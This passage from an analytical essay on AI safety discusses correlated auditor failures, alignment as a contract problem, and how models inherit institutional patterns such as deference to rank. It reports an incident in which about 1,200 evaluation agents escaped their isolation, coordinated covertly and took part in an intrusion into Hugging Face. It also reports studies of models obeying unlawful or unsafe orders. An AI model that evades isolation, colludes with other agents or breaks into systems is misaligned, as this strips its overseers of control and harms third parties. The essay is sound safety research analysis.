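If each auditor misses 10 per cent of cases, two independent auditors both miss 1 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5 per cent, and identical auditors both miss 10 per cent, the same as one auditor alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether safeguards would fail together in AI safety more generally, where researchers increasingly combine several imperfect ones and hope that they will not. The *Federalist Papers* also relied on officials' ambition to make them defend their own branch's powers. An auditing model has no career or office to defend, so its designers would have to find some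 other source of independence.

Formal rules can also fail because agents develop their own. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions and a division of labour. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation. Nobody has shown that the agents inherited these conventions from human text. Törnberg proposes testing which rules work by applying different rules to matched populations of agents. For example, a journal for AI researchers could require operators to earn credits by reviewing papers before they submit their own.

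The courtroom comparison also assumes that an agent in the role of judge does what judges are supposed to do. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) calls this assumption fragile and proposes testing it by giving a model a senior role, such as judging a case or weighing reviewers' reports for a conference, and changing one property of the material its subordinates supply. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that an agent may understand the norms of its role and still break them if it prioritises another goal.

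Anyone who wants to use the patterns that models inherit from human institutions also has to accept that models inherit the bad ones. If the title "judge" makes a model more impartial because it was trained on thousands of rulings, the title "junior analyst" may make it keep quiet because it was trained on text in which junior staff do so.

### Alignment as a contract problem

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the economics of delegation to alignment. In this theory, a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent whose qualities and actions it cannot fully observe. In the paper, the principal is an organisation that adopts a model, and the model is the agent.

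Some problems arise because the principal lacks information before the deal. The buyer of a used car cannot tell whether it is sound, and a company cannot see what values a model has learned. The company can screen the model with its own tests, or the developer can signal the model's quality by publishing information about it. Other problems arise after the deal. A project manager judged on meeting deadlines may deliver poor software on time. The usual remedies for these later problems are monitoring and incentives, such as a bonus that depends on user satisfaction.

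Deference to rank is a hidden quality that ordinary screening can miss, because a test with one user and no boss gives it no chance to appear. Kaltenpoth and Müller also build on a 2019 argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that relates faulty AI objectives to incomplete contracts, which do not cover every situation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also treats such gaps as inevitable and calls for continuing ways to settle disputes. Between people, unwritten norms fill many of the gaps. For example, a caterer hired to feed fifty guests cheaply knows not to serve spoiled fish, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Models that have absorbed such norms are more useful, but they can just as easily fill a gap with an office's norm of silence.

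The theory fits models imperfectly. An adopting company cannot offer a model a bonus, and only the developer controls the rewards in training. A more serious limitation is that the theory treats the problem from the principal's side. In the hiring study, the employer's own policy asked for the unlawful questions, so a model that picked them was serving its principal faithfully. The theory leaves out the harm to the applicant, who is not a party to the contract. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. A safety judgement therefore has to consider the people a faithful agent might harm.

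### Five questions

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any pattern.

1. Does it change actions or only style? Researchers can ignore the tone and compare the decisions, the facts included and the people informed. A polite opening is style, but a paragraph so gentle that the reader misses a warning has changed what happens.

2. Is it stronger than in people doing the same job? The useful measure is how much more the model changes under pressure than people do:

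   excess = (model under pressure − model without) − (people under pressure − people without)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the hiring study, the excess is (63.4 − 0) − (11.6 − 1.2), or 53 points. An excess of zero would not make the pattern acceptable, because the professionals also chose unlawful questions.

3. Does it survive post-training? Most users never meet a base model, so a habit that only base models have is mainly of scientific interest. A habit that post-training adds can be just as dangerous as an inherited one. Newer versions also need their own tests. Under a memo about an insurer's demands, 41.7 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's choices were unlawful but only 0.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

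4. Does it appear in the settings where models are deployed? A role-play between a head teacher and a teacher is weak evidence about an agent that handles invoices. A company could replay some of its own past tasks with the sender's rank changed and compare the results.

5. Would removing it cost something valuable? A model that ignores rank may also ignore a safety officer's order to stop, or skip an approval step that protects the public. After any correction, researchers should check that the model still follows legitimate orders and procedures.

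An inherited pattern is a safety problem if it leads to harmful actions in real deployments. Comparing the model with the people it would replace shows whether using it would make matters worse, and the drawbacks of removing the pattern affect the choice of remedy.

### Three findings judged

Two of the findings to judge are the higher compliance with superiors and the lower ethics scores of teams. The third comes from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an email test of the kind Jackall's work suggests. Players in a game played a human resources officer and wrote difficult emails, such as one refusing a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o judged the emails. People passed 23.5 per cent of the time, and the two best models 48 and 54 per cent.

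The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's varied widely. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic too. Larger models also agreed more with one another about which emails were good. If models come to write and sort office mail, people may learn to write the kind of email that models judge to be good.

| Question | Compliance with superiors | Converging email style | Ethics gap in teams |
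|---|---|---|---|
| Actions or style? | Actions, but only as written replies | Mostly style | Actions, in software and business plans |
| Stronger than in people? | Unknown | More uniform than the game's players | Unknown |
| Survives post-training? | Yes, as a small gap | Yes | Yes, but it varies greatly by model and task |
| Appears in deployment? | Not shown | Probably | Plausible, but not measured |
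| Cost of removal? | Low for unsafe requests | Moderate, since the style often helps | High if every agent oversteps its task, low with a safety lead |
| Verdict | A minor risk | Not a safety problem unless it hides warnings | A safety problem |
| Confidence | Low | Medium | High for the affected models, but low that the gap is inherited |

Greater compliance with superiors is a minor risk because the difference between ranks is small compared with the overall compliance rate. If rank had no effect on GPT-5, the model would still comply with about 5 per cent of unsafe requests. When the prompt told GPT-5 not to let rank affect its responses, it complied with 0.3 per cent or less of the requests from either rank. A small Llama model given the same instruction still complied with 6.8 per cent of superiors' requests and 5.3 per cent of subordinates'. Some of the requests are mild, such as telling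 a dirty joke.

The evidence on the causes is weak too. The study reports two different gaps for the larger Llama model, 2.1 points in its main results and 1.1 in its comparison of model sizes. It attributes the effect mainly to pretraining and the conversation itself, because a later stage of post-training made little difference. But it compared only two stages of post-training, which cannot show what the base model would have done.

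The rank of the person giving an instruction may not be what makes agents comply. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along with a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time, with no consistent difference between a casual remark by a few people and an order from the top. In the hiring study, a memo from senior management had less effect than one from the hiring manager, and impersonal demands from company policy or an insurer had the most effect. However, the memos asked for different things, so the comparison is rough.

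Some evidence suggests that the email style reaches people's own writing. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) found that AI drafts moved American and Japanese writers away from their own cultures' norms, especially when the draft clashed with those norms. That may be a cultural loss, but it isn't dangerous in itself. It could become dangerous if a model softened a blunt report that a machine's brakes had failed. Researchers could test this by giving readers either the original or the rewritten report and asking whether they would stop the machine. Nguyen and colleagues note that an angry complaint sometimes needs its strong wording. One model they tested could hardly write in a cold, informal way without examples to copy.

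Whether a team of agents is a safety problem does not depend on how well a human team would do. With Mythos Preview, a team of copies produced programs that missed far more patients with sepsis than a single agent's did, and a hospital choosing between the two needs to know that. The tasks were artificial, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that real incidents have followed the same general pattern, in which a group lacks safety properties that its members have. The evidence that the team inherited this gap from human offices is weak, because dividing the task could explain much of it.

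### The missing human comparisons

The hiring study needed only about 40 professionals for each condition, so a similar comparison for unsafe requests would be affordable, but nobody has published one. Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give apparent electric shocks, are no substitute because the task was so different.

Human comparisons are much harder to run for teams. Repeating the sepsis experiment with people would take about 270 participants for each version (30 teams of nine), and most of them would need to be able to program. Shen and colleagues leave the comparison with human organisations to future work.

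Even a good baseline has limits, because recruiters in an online study cannot lose their jobs for ignoring the memo or be sued for obeying it. The 11.6 per cent figure may therefore overstate or understate how often recruiters would obey such a memo at work.

### Who would have to act

Developers should deal with patterns that appear across many workplaces, because they can change a model for all its users. This is especially true when the deployer has little reason to help. A line about employment law in the prompt would greatly reduce unlawful questions, but an employer that wrote an unlawful policy is unlikely to add one. OpenAI's newer models did much better than its older ones even without that line, which suggests that developers can make progress, although the study does not show which changes were responsible.

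Addressing the team gap falls more to the deployer, because the deployer decides how to divide the work and whom to put in charge of the whole. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification improved the worst sepsis runs as well as the average. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that tests of a single agent do not predict how a team will behave, so a deployer has to test the team it plans to use. Developers could help by publishing test results for standard teams. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that developers may also be able to reduce the gap in training.

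The two kinds of remedy can conflict, because a safety lead needs colleagues who accept its right to change their work. Models trained to disregard rank altogether might object to bad orders more often, but they might also overrule the one agent responsible for the patients.
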